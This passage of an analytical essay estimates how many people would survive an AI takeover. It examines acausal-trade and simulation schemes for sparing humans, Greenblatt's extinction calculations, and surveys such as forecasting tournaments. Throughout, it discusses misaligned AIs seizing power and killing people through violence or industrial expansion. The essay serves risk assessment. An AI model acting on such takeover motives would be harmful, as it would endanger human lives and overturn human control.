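Matolcsi answered that the AI, like the simulators, doesn't know which worlds physics really produces, so every odd detail of its surroundings, from the strength of gravity to the name of its creator, is equally surprising whether the world is real or simulated. Suppose an AI knows only that half of all civilisations succeed and that each successful one runs two simulations of a takeover. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so the AI should put the chance that it is in a simulation at 2/3, even after learning its creator's name.

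The two men agreed to let judges settle the matter for $100, but Soares conceded while they were working out the terms. He accepted that simulators could wait until a real alien species within their territory was about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that species as their sample. They would then be drawing from roughly the same range of AIs that physics produces. Even with a much less accurate sample, an AI should accept the trade if the simulation is convincing and the AI can't predict any difference between the values of simulated and real AIs.

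The concession removes an objection that had looked decisive, but not the objections about weight and correlated failure. One later participant still thought Soares had been right the first time. Soares still believed it would be hard to fool a superintelligence about where it was, but he regarded that point as largely moot, because successful civilisations could still make deals with the AIs of real aliens in their own territory. He thought all these schemes amounted to the possibility that somebody might buy us.

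### Cooperation without a particular partner

A related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, is based on the claim that a large enough universe would contain huge numbers of agents that reason alike but want different things. If an AI decides to help other agents' goals wherever it would lose little by doing so, its decision is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are deciding the same, and some of them will be able to help its own goals. An AI might therefore spare people because many distant agents would want it to. This reasoning requires neither an insurance pool nor a prediction of a particular AI.

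Soares's entropy argument has less force here because nobody has to find out which AI to reward. But the AI must accept that evidence about distant agents' choices is a reason to act, and an AI that follows causal decision theory would not. It must also estimate what those agents want, and they might care more about other things than about the survival of weaker creatures.

JamesFaville gave rough odds for all of these routes. If humanity didn't survive in some way that took fewer resources, he saw a 30% chance that it would survive to a substantial extent through some kind of insurance trade. He gave 15% to something like evidential cooperation and 10% to schemes that resemble it but differ in more important ways. The figures shouldn't simply be added, because the 30% is conditional and several routes could work in the same future.

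Greenblatt ended his exchange with Soares by agreeing that distant benefactors were more likely to save humanity out of kindness than as part of an insurance scheme. As a wild guess, he gave insurance a 35% chance of mattering if kindness didn't already provide enough, or 20% if Soares's gloomier view of humanity's prospects was right.

### How sure anyone can be

A more recent exchange shows how uncertain the foundations still are. Tom Davidson (2026), in *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, argued that our period of history is what a civilisation would simulate if it wanted to trade acausally. The period comes shortly before anyone can make permanent deals, so a simulation would reveal who ends up with power, what they value and whether they would trade. Even people who simulated our world for entertainment could sell that information to neighbours who wanted to trade.

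A critic in the discussion replied that nobody can be very sure acausal trade happens, because every known decision theory has serious flaws. The critic added that whoever runs the simulation may follow a theory that forbids such trades, or we may have nothing they want. Someone defending Davidson answered that a person can know murder is wrong without having solved ethics. Evidential and updateless decision theory both seem to support acausal trade, and even causal decision theory allows the version that uses simulations. Some trade would take place if some powerful agents followed any one of these theories.

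The critic wasn't persuaded that agreement among today's theories counts for much. Decision theory had existed for half a century before anyone thought the updateless approach worth investigating, so philosophers may still be missing something equally important. This is a strong reason to distrust high confidence in either direction, since an undiscovered theory could favour trade as easily as rule it out.

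The critic also described how trade could break down even among agents who believe in it. There are too many civilisations for any one to simulate them all, so each can study only a sample and base its policy on that. A civilisation might then give nothing and still benefit from the generosity of others that never examined it, and if enough civilisations did this, trade would collapse.

The reply was that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each is simulated by a million others on average, so others would probably notice a cheat. Each civilisation could reward only those it sees rewarding the civilisations they simulate. This rule would sustain itself once everyone followed it, but civilisations that can never communicate would all have to arrive at it independently. The reply did not resolve whether they could.

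## Combining the steps into one estimate

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill half of all people on average. To reach these figures, he combines the deaths in a takeover, what the AI would give up by sparing people, and the AI's possible motives. He gives nearly all of his inputs, so anyone can redo the calculation and see which guesses it depends on.

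### Greenblatt's calculation

Most of the extinction risk in his estimate comes from the industrial expansion. He thinks it 85% likely that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive, with a 20% chance that something such as impatience or a race defeats it. The chance that a small motivation exists and is enough is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounds to 70%.

Greenblatt also sees a 30% chance of a large motivation, which would probably overcome these obstacles. He guesses that this reduces the 20% to about 15%. If a large motivation always overcame them, the figure would fall to 13%, so he seems to allow for a few exceptions. The calculation becomes

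0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

That leaves 28% for futures in which the motivation is missing or too weak. He lowers this to about 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. That is his estimate of the chance that AI industry kills a high share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Greenblatt adds three amounts to turn these chances into an average death toll. Extinction contributes 15 percentage points. The 10% of futures in which industry kills a high share of people, but not everyone, contribute 7 points, which implies that about 70% of people die in them on average. Futures in which industry kills a smaller share contribute another 7 points. The total is 29%, or roughly 30%.

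Takeover violence and hostile motives come on top of this.

| Source of deaths | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% |
| Hostile motives | 4% | Not given, but an 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 25%, on the same condition |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, but adding them counts some futures twice. An AI that hated people might also have had an industry that would have killed them all. If the three dangers are independent, humanity's chance of avoiding all of them is

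0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78

so the chance of extinction is about 22%. Greenblatt rounds it to 25%.

Whether the causes of extinction are independent hardly matters for this sum, because Greenblatt's 5% for the takeover applies only to the 85% of futures in which industry doesn't cause extinction. The takeover therefore adds about 4 points to the 15% from industry. Hostile motives add another 0 to 4 points, so the total is between 19% and 23%, slightly below his rounded figure.

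He next says that about 35% of people die in the futures without extinction. The average across all takeovers is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

or about half of humanity. He doesn't explain the 35%, but his other figures lead to almost the same number. When humanity survives, industry kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover kills about 21%. Hostile motives kill about 3%, if "many deaths" means 70% of people as it does for industry. If each danger kills its share of the people whom the others would have spared, the combined share is

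1 − 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97 ≈ 0.36

So the estimate is consistent, apart from some generous rounding. Whether the inputs are any good is a separate matter.

An average death toll of 35% also need not be a likely one. In the replies to Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a participant called Linch said that a death rate of anything like 35% seemed implausible, and that under 5% or over 95% was more likely even in a very violent takeover. Like Levin's two peaks, this is compatible with Greenblatt's average. The average would be 35% if about a third of the takeovers that humanity survived killed 97% of people and the rest killed 2%. But Greenblatt has questioned whether killing 90% of people would help an AI win much more than killing 30% would, which is a reason to expect some tolls in between.

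### Changing one input at a time

One reader of Greenblatt's notes complained that they never knew how seriously to take any of the percentages. It helps to see how much the final estimate changes when one of them does.

For that we need to know why Greenblatt gives industry a 15% chance of causing extinction, which he doesn't say. A simple interpretation fits his numbers. He thinks everyone would die if the AI had no motivation to spare people, and he gives a 15% chance that it has none. The other 10 points would then come from AIs that want people alive but don't do enough about it. If m is the chance of at least a small motivation, the overall chance of extinction is

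1 − m × 0.96 × 0.95

The table uses this interpretation and treats the three dangers as independent. Each row changes one thing and leaves Greenblatt's other inputs alone.

| Change | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 50% |
| A small motivation is 95% likely, not 85% | 13% | 45% |
| A small motivation is 50% likely | 54% | 71% |
| A small motivation is 12.5% likely | 89% | 93% |
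| A small motivation falls short half the time, not 15% | 22% | 61% |
| Hostile motives are twice as likely | 26% | 54% |
| The takeover causes extinction 20% of the time, not 5% | 35% | 58% |
| The takeover kills nobody | 18% | 34% |

The chance of extinction depends mainly on whether the AI has any reason to keep people alive, and doubling the chance of hostile motives barely changes it. The average death toll also depends on how violent the takeover is. If an AI took power without killing anyone, the average would fall by 16 percentage points but the chance of extinction by only 4.

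The 12.5% row comes from the sceptical reader who imagined an AI weighing people against stars. He calls Greenblatt's reasoning reasonable and shares many of his intuitions, but can't give more than 10–15% for the AI caring "even a little bit". His figures of 1% for kindness, 1% for trade with branches where humanity solved alignment and 5–10% for aliens add up to 7–12%, so 12.5% is, if anything, high. Two people can therefore accept the same argument but reach 22% and 89% because they disagree about one input.

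The sceptic's result is less certain than Greenblatt's because it relies more on the interpretation behind the table. If industry were instead equally likely to cause extinction whether the motivation is missing or too weak, at about 54% (15 points out of 28), Greenblatt's total would stay the same, but the sceptic's would drop from 89% to 53%. The 89% figure fits better with Greenblatt's statement that everyone would die if the AI had no motive to spare them.

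The reader who compared peaches and apples thinks Greenblatt has his 20% backwards, because a small motivation fails by default and would matter only if the AI's mind had some extra feature. But an AI that always prefers another galaxy has no small motivation in Greenblatt's sense, so the objection should lower the 85% and not change the 20%. Changing both for this reason would count the same objection twice.

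Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic in the later discussion, raising the chance of mass death from industry to perhaps 35% and putting the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at about 25%. It is unclear whether the 25% covers extinction from industry alone, which would raise the total from 22% to 32%, or from all causes, which would leave the total unchanged.

### Out of which futures?

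Levin gives a 29% chance that a superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. His 29% is close to Greenblatt's 25%, but that doesn't necessarily mean the two men nearly agree.

But Levin also says that expected fatalities are about 89% given a takeover. His three percentages don't produce that number directly. If half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, then the average over all three is

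0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33

To reach 89%, we have to leave out the 63% and divide by what remains:

(29 + 4) / (29 + 8) = 33 / 37 ≈ 0.89

So Levin seems to treat the 63% as futures in which no takeover happens. He doesn't say this, and it is an inference from the arithmetic, but the match is hard to explain otherwise. His 29% is then a share of all futures, whereas Greenblatt's 25% is a share of takeovers. The comparable figure for Levin is 29 out of 37, or 78%, about three times Greenblatt's. (It would be a little lower without the remnant in the zoo, whom Greenblatt would count as survivors.)

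The same inference conflicts with Levin's view that an AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. Once the 63% is excluded, no takeovers remain in which fewer than 1% die, so the first of his two peaks disappears. Near-total death makes up 78% of takeovers, and the other 22% fall in the middle range that he considers a narrow target. If he thought some takeovers would kill very few people, he would have to move them from the excluded 63% into the denominator. If they made up 13 of those 63 percentage points, expected fatalities given a takeover would be 33 out of 50, or 66%.

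Levin describes his 89% as arithmetically closer to Soares and Yudkowsky but geometrically closer to Greenblatt. In percentage points, 89 is much nearer to 100 than to 50. But Greenblatt's expected survival rate of 50% is less than five times Levin's 11%, while Levin's rate is 110 times that of someone who expects one person in a thousand to survive.

The philosopher William MacAskill, replying to Hutchinson, is far more hopeful. He thinks that if humanity loses power to AI, the chance that the species survives past 2100 is above 50% and perhaps 80% or more. This estimate can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 75% chance of survival, because the two cover different cases. MacAskill's covers disempowerment, which he thinks people would feel fairly fine about in most cases, and Greenblatt's narrower definition of takeover leaves out at least some of those cases.

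To see how much this could matter, suppose that 60% of MacAskill's cases are peaceful transfers of power that everyone survives. The remaining 40% have to account for all the extinctions. For the species to survive 80% of the time overall, its chance in those cases would be

(0.80 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.50

On that assumption, MacAskill would be more pessimistic than Greenblatt about hostile takeovers. The 60% is invented, and he would probably reject some of this reasoning, because he argues that even a hostile AI would need only a tiny motive to keep some people alive. His 80% also refers to the species, which a few thousand survivors could continue, so we can infer little from it about how many people would die.

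### When several hopes fail together

Greenblatt's 85% for a small motivation combines kindness with trade. In the later discussion he put a 35% chance on the AI itself caring enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive, enough for about six months' delay by Ord's figures. He put a 75% chance on trade giving it a reason to spend that much. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

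1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84

This is almost exactly the original 85%. But the 75% chance that trade works applies only if the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers it more for some other outcome. If there is a 60% chance that both conditions hold, the chance that trade works falls to 45% and the combined chance falls to 64%.

Kindness and trade aren't independent either. A critic in the discussion of the Redwood Research notes asked whether Greenblatt's optimism about both came from thinking that niceness is natural. Greenblatt agreed that there was an underlying correlation. If he learned that humans, after reflection, wouldn't care about rescuing other humans, he would expect less from both trading partners and the AI. In the extreme case, the AI would be kind only in futures where trade would have saved people anyway, so kindness would add nothing to the 45%.

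The formula behind the table gives a 23% chance of extinction if the chance of a small motivation is 84%, about 41% if it is 64%, and 59% if it is 45%. Applying the conditions on trade and letting the hopes for kindness and trade overlap is enough to more than double the estimate, even if the chance of kindness stays the same.

The critic's own numbers are lower. He thinks trade shouldn't get more than a 50% chance of saving people from something like death, and that niceness shouldn't get more than about 25%. He would personally go lower on both. Even if we accept his upper limits, we can combine them in three ways:

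- If trade and niceness never work in the same future, the chances add up to 75%.
- If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 62.5%.
- If niceness works only where trade does too, the chance is 50%.

People who list many possible reasons for an AI to spare humanity often add them up as if no two could ever apply together.

Some failures weaken only one of these reasons an AI might spare people. One reader gave even odds that an AI would end up maximising whatever it wanted most. This would undermine kindness, since a minor fondness for people would lose out, but such an AI could still spare them in return for paperclips. Impatience is worse because it weakens both kindness and trade with distant aliens.

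A takeover is itself a reason to lower the odds of kindness, because it suggests that alignment went badly wrong. Imagine 200 worlds that build powerful AI. In 100 of them, developers almost solve alignment. AI takes over in 10 of these, and 80% of the AIs care enough about people to spare them. In the other 100, alignment fails badly, AI takes over in 60, and only 20% of the AIs care. Half the AIs in the 200 worlds care about people. Among the 70 that take over, however, the number that care is

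10 × 0.80 + 60 × 0.20 = 20

or 29%. A person who judged the AI's likely kindness from AI systems in general would be far too hopeful about the ones that seize power.

The sceptic's 1% for kindness rests on this kind of reasoning. He is also pessimistic about trade because he expects humanity's death, if it happens, to be "fairly overdetermined". In that case, few branches would have avoided it, and the survivors in them would have very little to bargain with. The same bad news therefore removes both kindness and trade as reasons for hope.

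This argument is stronger against a large motivation to spare people than a small one. An AI that cared a great deal about people might refuse to take over, but one that would give up only a billionth of the universe for them has nearly as much reason to seize power as one that would give up nothing. If Greenblatt is right that impatient AIs have less reason to attempt a takeover, then a takeover is also weak evidence that the AI is patient, which improves people's odds.

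Greenblatt's 85% already assumes a takeover, so reducing it because a takeover has happened would double-count the takeover. The correction applies to estimates that start from something else, such as how friendly today's models seem.

### Judging someone else's estimate

There is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, as Axios points out. But it is still possible to find out what an estimate means and whether its parts fit together. These questions catch most of the mistakes:

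1. What does the number count? Some people who give a "p(doom)", their best guess at the chance of an AI catastrophe, mean literal extinction. Others include the collapse of civilisation.
2. Out of which futures? The estimate may cover all of them, only those with a hostile takeover, or every future in which people lose power.
3. By when? Greenblatt allows 300 years after the takeover for extinction, and MacAskill stops at 2100.
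4. Do the parts produce the total without counting a death or an objection twice?
5. Which input changes the answer most, and what is the evidence for that one?
6. Could one fact make several of the parts fail at once?

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, provides some practice. The essay gives a 20% chance that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, the author sees "an additional 30% chance" that they otherwise permanently curtail human potential. The 30% applies only to the remaining 80% of futures, so the total is

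0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

and not 50%.

Dividing 20 by 44 to get a 45% chance of extinction given a takeover would also be a mistake, because the other 24 points aren't all takeovers. They include partly misaligned AIs, but also AIs that serve an abhorrent regime, and nuclear war or a bioweapon on the way to superintelligence. If only a third of those points were AI takeovers, the chance would be 20 out of 28, or 71%. The essay doesn't give the split, so we can't tell from its figures whether the author is more or less hopeful than Greenblatt about surviving a takeover.

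The last question on the list applies to the author's optimism about alignment. He can think of many ways for humanity to succeed, and says that misalignment "needs to survive all of them". Suppose there are five such ways, each with a 50% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. But if they all depend on the same unproven assumption, that chance could be as high as 50%.

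## Checking the estimate against surveys and other methods

Greenblatt estimates who would survive if an AI takeover happened. Others have listed ways humanity could avoid disaster, or asked forecasters and researchers how likely disaster is. Similar answers from these methods would make his estimate more believable, but most of them don't measure survival after a takeover.

### Four routes to safety

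*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with a two-step argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. People survive if either step fails. Each step can fail in two main ways, which gives four "survival stories", any of which would have to hold for a few thousand years.

In a technical plateau, nobody ever builds an AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard. The philosophers object that AI systems may help to improve AI, so that each gain speeds up the next. They also doubt that destroying humanity would take a superintelligence, since millions of AIs of roughly human ability might be able to do it if they controlled much of the economy and weaponry. Sceptics reply that bigger language models won't learn to plan, or will run out of human data to train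 on. But those problems might delay powerful AI by only a few decades.

In a cultural plateau, people ban the research. Governments would have to agree that AI is dangerous enough, give up its benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. The philosophers think an accident could cause this if it was large, clearly the AI's fault and hard to blame on one fixable flaw. The Hindenburg disaster, for example, ended the development of airships. But cars kill over a million people a year and are still legal, and no accident has ever held back a technology for a thousand years.

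The third route is alignment, in which powerful AIs exist but don't have the goal of destroying humanity. They don't have to be benevolent, and an AI devoted to obscure mathematics would qualify. But companies will train AIs to help some people at the expense of others, and almost any AI would compete with people for resources and resist their control. If an indifferent AI left for space, its developers would have no use for it and would go back to trying to build one they could exploit. The philosophers also doubt that training a model on people's ratings of its answers will give it goals that hold up in new situations.

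The last route is oversight, in which people can always detect and disable a dangerous AI. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human operator or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up over thousands of years. If the chance of destruction were only 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting 3,000 years would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

AIs could help make other AIs safe, but the philosophers expect safety to fall behind at times. They also suspect that developers who had a safe system would keep making it more powerful until it was no longer safe.

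### Multiplying the failures

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. Write T, C, A and O for the failure of the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. Then

P(doom) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T, C) × P(O | T, C, A)

If each route has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, it is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, or about 66%. Both results match the philosophers' table, which lists each route's chance of success, while the version below lists the chances of failure.

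| Character | Technical plateau fails | Cultural plateau fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

The totals in the original table are right, but the caption and text contain mistakes. Following the caption's instruction to multiply the chances of success would give the strong optimist the pessimist's result and vice versa. The text says the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio of their chances of doom. Their chances of survival (99.99% and 34%) differ only by a factor of about three. Giving every route a 5% to 25% chance of success should also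 produce a doom estimate of 32% to 81%, not the 24% to 81% in the paper.

None of this damages the main argument, which is that people who dismiss the risk must be very confident about something. Even if the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight need a 75% chance of preventing doom in the remaining 20% of cases to bring its overall probability down to 5%.

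The result depends on how many routes are listed and whether they could fail together. As Cappelen and colleagues point out, AIs in conflict with people would be harder to oversee, so anyone who assumes that alignment has failed should expect less from oversight. Raising oversight's chance of failure from 50% to 80% would raise the moderate optimist's estimate from 6% to 10%.

### Where survival under AI rule fits in

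This method measures the chance of escaping the catastrophe, which differs from the chance of surviving it. The philosophers count extinction as doom, but also two outcomes in which people would still be alive: a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can't make meaningful choices.

The philosophers also don't count every takeover as doom. They exclude cases where AIs hold political power but people remain fairly free in their own lives, and place these under alignment, as stories of "subjugation". In a harsh version, the AIs seize the Earth and keep people in a kind of wildlife refuge. In a happier one, they run the world government and otherwise let people flourish. The philosophers think their objections to alignment may matter less here, because people would be no threat to the AIs and would deprive them only of the resources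 people used. But they concede in a footnote that life in the refuge may be too restricted to count fully as survival on some definitions.

Even rescue by aliens or a simulator has a place in the scheme, as an unusual form of oversight.

So a P(doom) from this method can't be compared with Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction. Imagine 100 takeovers in which 25 end in extinction, 30 leave people closely confined and 45 leave them free in their daily lives. Greenblatt would count 75 survivals, while Cappelen and colleagues would count 45 and credit those to alignment, even though the AIs had seized power against their developers' wishes.

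### The 2022 forecasting tournament

We could calculate the chance of surviving a disaster if the same people estimated both the chance of the disaster and the chance of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, collected both numbers in 2022 from 169 experts and "superforecasters" in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, mostly in the short term.

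One question was whether AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Another was whether AI would cause extinction, which included reducing the population below 5,000. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The last column below is one minus extinction divided by catastrophe. For superforecasters in 2100, for example, it is

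1 − 0.38 / 2.13 ≈ 0.82

| Group | By | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied survival after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 96% |
| Superforecasters | 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 82% |
| AI experts | 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 78% |
| AI experts | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 75% |

The experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the two groups were much closer on whether anyone would survive it. They were closer still for the second half of the century. Subtracting the 2050 figures from the 2100 ones shows that extinction makes up 0.35 of the superforecasters' 1.40 percentage points of catastrophe risk in that period (25%) and 1.9 of the experts' 7 points (27%).

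These ratios are only a rough guide, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three people give catastrophe chances of 1%, 10% and 20%, and extinction chances of 0.9%, 1% and 18%. Dividing the median extinction chance (1%) by the median catastrophe chance (10%) gives a one-in-ten chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction, but two of the three people put that chance at nine in ten. We would need the individual answers to tell whether something similar happened in the tournament.

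The questions don't match exactly either. An AI that slowly let humanity die out over a century could cause extinction without killing a tenth of the population in any five-year period. If only a few thousand people survived, in a zoo, that would count as extinction here but as survival under Greenblatt's definition.

The experts' 75% matches Greenblatt's chance of survival given a takeover mostly by coincidence. The tournament's catastrophes include people using AI as a weapon, which would probably leave survivors more often than a takeover would, and exclude takeovers that kill fewer than a tenth of humanity. Suppose that takeovers make up only 6 of the 12 percentage points the experts gave to catastrophe, that they account for all 3 points of extinction, and that less deadly takeovers add another 2 points. The chance of extinction given a takeover would then be 3 out of 8, or 38%. This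 split is invented, but the published medians don't rule it out.

The forecasters' arguments about survival included familiar ones about remote populations, resources in space and wars between AIs.

In a follow-up survey, some of the superforecasters and experts also estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if human-level AI arrived by 2070. The medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, up from 0.225% and 2% for the same people without that assumption. These are still not estimates of survival after a takeover, because human-level AI might arrive without one.

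### Questions that combine two outcomes

Most surveys combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them for the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

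In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees to estimate the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would count too.

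Neither survey can tell us the odds of survival. If E is the chance of extinction and D the chance that people live on without power, each respondent gives only the sum E + D. The share of these bad futures in which people survive is

D / (E + D)

and a total of 25% is compatible with any value from zero to one. Someone who gives 24 points to extinction expects people to survive in 4% of the bad futures, and someone who gives it 1 point expects survival in 96%. One respondent at the summit put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. If that person's total had been 25%, people would survive in more than 60% of the bad futures. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, so respondents didn't even agree about what D meant.

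The wording of a survey question can change the answers, but it is hard to tell by how much unless everything else stays the same. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different versions of its question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, all three versions had medians of 5% or 10% in 2023, even though one covered only the next hundred years. Every respondent also estimated the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", but extinction was only an example of such outcomes, so the answers don't give a separate probability for it.

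The audience at a public event at Harvard University answered a modified version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the added word "unimpeded", but also to the audience being self-selected, to respondents picking a range instead of giving their own number, and to more than two years of AI progress. The comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the wording.

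The gap was even larger in a follow-up to the tournament. In 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to find the source of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their final medians for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 as 20% and 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and included major falls in population and very low wellbeing, the medians were 40% and 30%, so the ratio between them fell from about 170 to 1.3. Both the period and the list of outcomes had changed, so we can't tell which mattered more. The groups also disagreed about whether killing every living person would remain difficult for an advanced AI, which directly affects estimates of human survival.

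Neither of the 2026 surveys separates extinction from disempowerment, so the four-year-old tournament still comes closest of these to a survey of survival odds. It would be better to ask people to assume an AI takeover and then divide 100 points among extinction, confinement, storage as records and a free life under AI rule. Each person's answer would then be a survival estimate, with no need to divide one group's median by another.

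### How much weight the numbers deserve

Forecasters usually earn trust by being right about similar events, but nobody has a record of predicting AI takeovers. The tournament tried to address this by rewarding people for predicting the other forecasters' answers. The superforecasters who did best at this were less worried about extinction. Their median forecasts were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction by 2100, which implies a 95% chance of survival after a catastrophe. But they did better than the experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

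By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. But across all the answered questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so the experts' better AI forecasts give little reason to trust them more about extinction.

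The underestimate matters less for survival odds than for the risk itself. If forecasters put both the chance of catastrophe and the chance of extinction four times too low because they expected powerful AI too late, the ratio between the two would stay the same. But in both groups, extinction makes up a larger share of catastrophe by 2100 than by 2050, perhaps because forecasters expected later AI to be more capable. If that AI arrives sooner than they expected, survival odds should fall sooner too.

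More discussion might not help much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of argument in the tournament barely changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

It is also unclear whom to ask. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts know little about the core ideas of AI safety. Participants in the 2026 summit knew those ideas well, but a critic pointed out that the organisers had invited them partly because they shared certain views. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate of the danger is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild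 guess".

Survival after a takeover is harder to forecast than the takeover itself, because it also depends on the motives of an AI that doesn't exist yet. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain after a takeover, or nearly impossible, could treat the tournament's numbers as a reason to look for a mistake in their own estimate. The numbers aren't precise enough to help anyone choose between a 25% and a 50% chance of extinction.

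## What the survival odds change in an overall risk assessment

How much the odds of survival matter depends on what a person fears losing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI takes over. If 25% of takeovers end in extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, the overall chance of extinction is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%. With a more pessimistic figure of 90%, it is 18%.

### One risk, three losses

Someone who cares about the people now alive will count deaths. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill half of humanity on average, and his method gives about 93% when roughly nine takeovers in ten end in extinction. Expected deaths in the hopeful case are then

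0.20 × 0.50 × 8.3 billion = 830 million

and in the grim case about 1.5 billion.

Someone who mainly wants humanity to go on existing will compare the 5% with the 18%.

Other people care most about the long-term future, and value it in proportion to the resources that go to good ends. Suppose that survivors keep a billionth of what humanity could have had and that the AI does nothing worthwhile with the rest. If s is the chance that humanity survives a takeover, the expected loss is

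0.20 × (1 − s / 1,000,000,000)

Whether s is 75% or 10%, the result falls short of 20% by less than a billionth.

| What the person values | Expected loss, hopeful case | Expected loss, grim case | Grim loss relative to hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people now alive | 10% of them | 19% of them | 1.9 times |
| Humanity's continued existence | 5% | 18% | 3.6 times |
| The long-term future | 20% | 20% | The same |

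The survival odds could still matter in the last row as evidence about the AI's character. An AI that spares people out of kindness might also do something good with its other galaxies. If such AIs create a future a tenth as good as the best one, and AIs that kill everyone create nothing of value, the loss is 18.5% in the hopeful case and 19.8% in the grim one. Survival is not evidence of a better future if the AI spares people only because someone rewards it. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also mentions AIs that pursue a crude proxy from their training and produce a universe somewhat worse than an empty one, so the loss from a takeover could exceed everything humanity stood to gain.

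### Why the odds may not change priorities

Greenblatt says people with typical worldviews shouldn't act very differently if they expect a takeover to kill 90% of people rather than 25%, or if they put the chance of extinction at 90% rather than 10% (last row of the table). Survivors would still have lost control, and the AI would probably make much worse use of the universe.

Christiano gives a similar reason in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he says he cares a lot about humanity building an excellent civilisation, not only about whether people die. He also finds the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. That second reason doesn't depend on the distant future. A programme that cut the chance of takeover from 20% to 19% would save 42 million lives in expectation in the hopeful case and 77 million in the grim case. Even the lower figure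 is about two-thirds of the world's annual deaths, so hardly anyone would pay for the programme in the grim case but refuse in the hopeful one.

The argument is weaker when risks compete for the same money. Suppose a government could cut either the chance of an AI takeover by 1 percentage point or the chance of extinction from an engineered disease by 0.5 points. If it cares only about extinction, the survival odds decide the choice, because the AI programme would cut extinction risk by 0.25 points in the hopeful case and 0.9 points in the grim one. If it cares about the long-term future, it should choose the AI programme in both cases.

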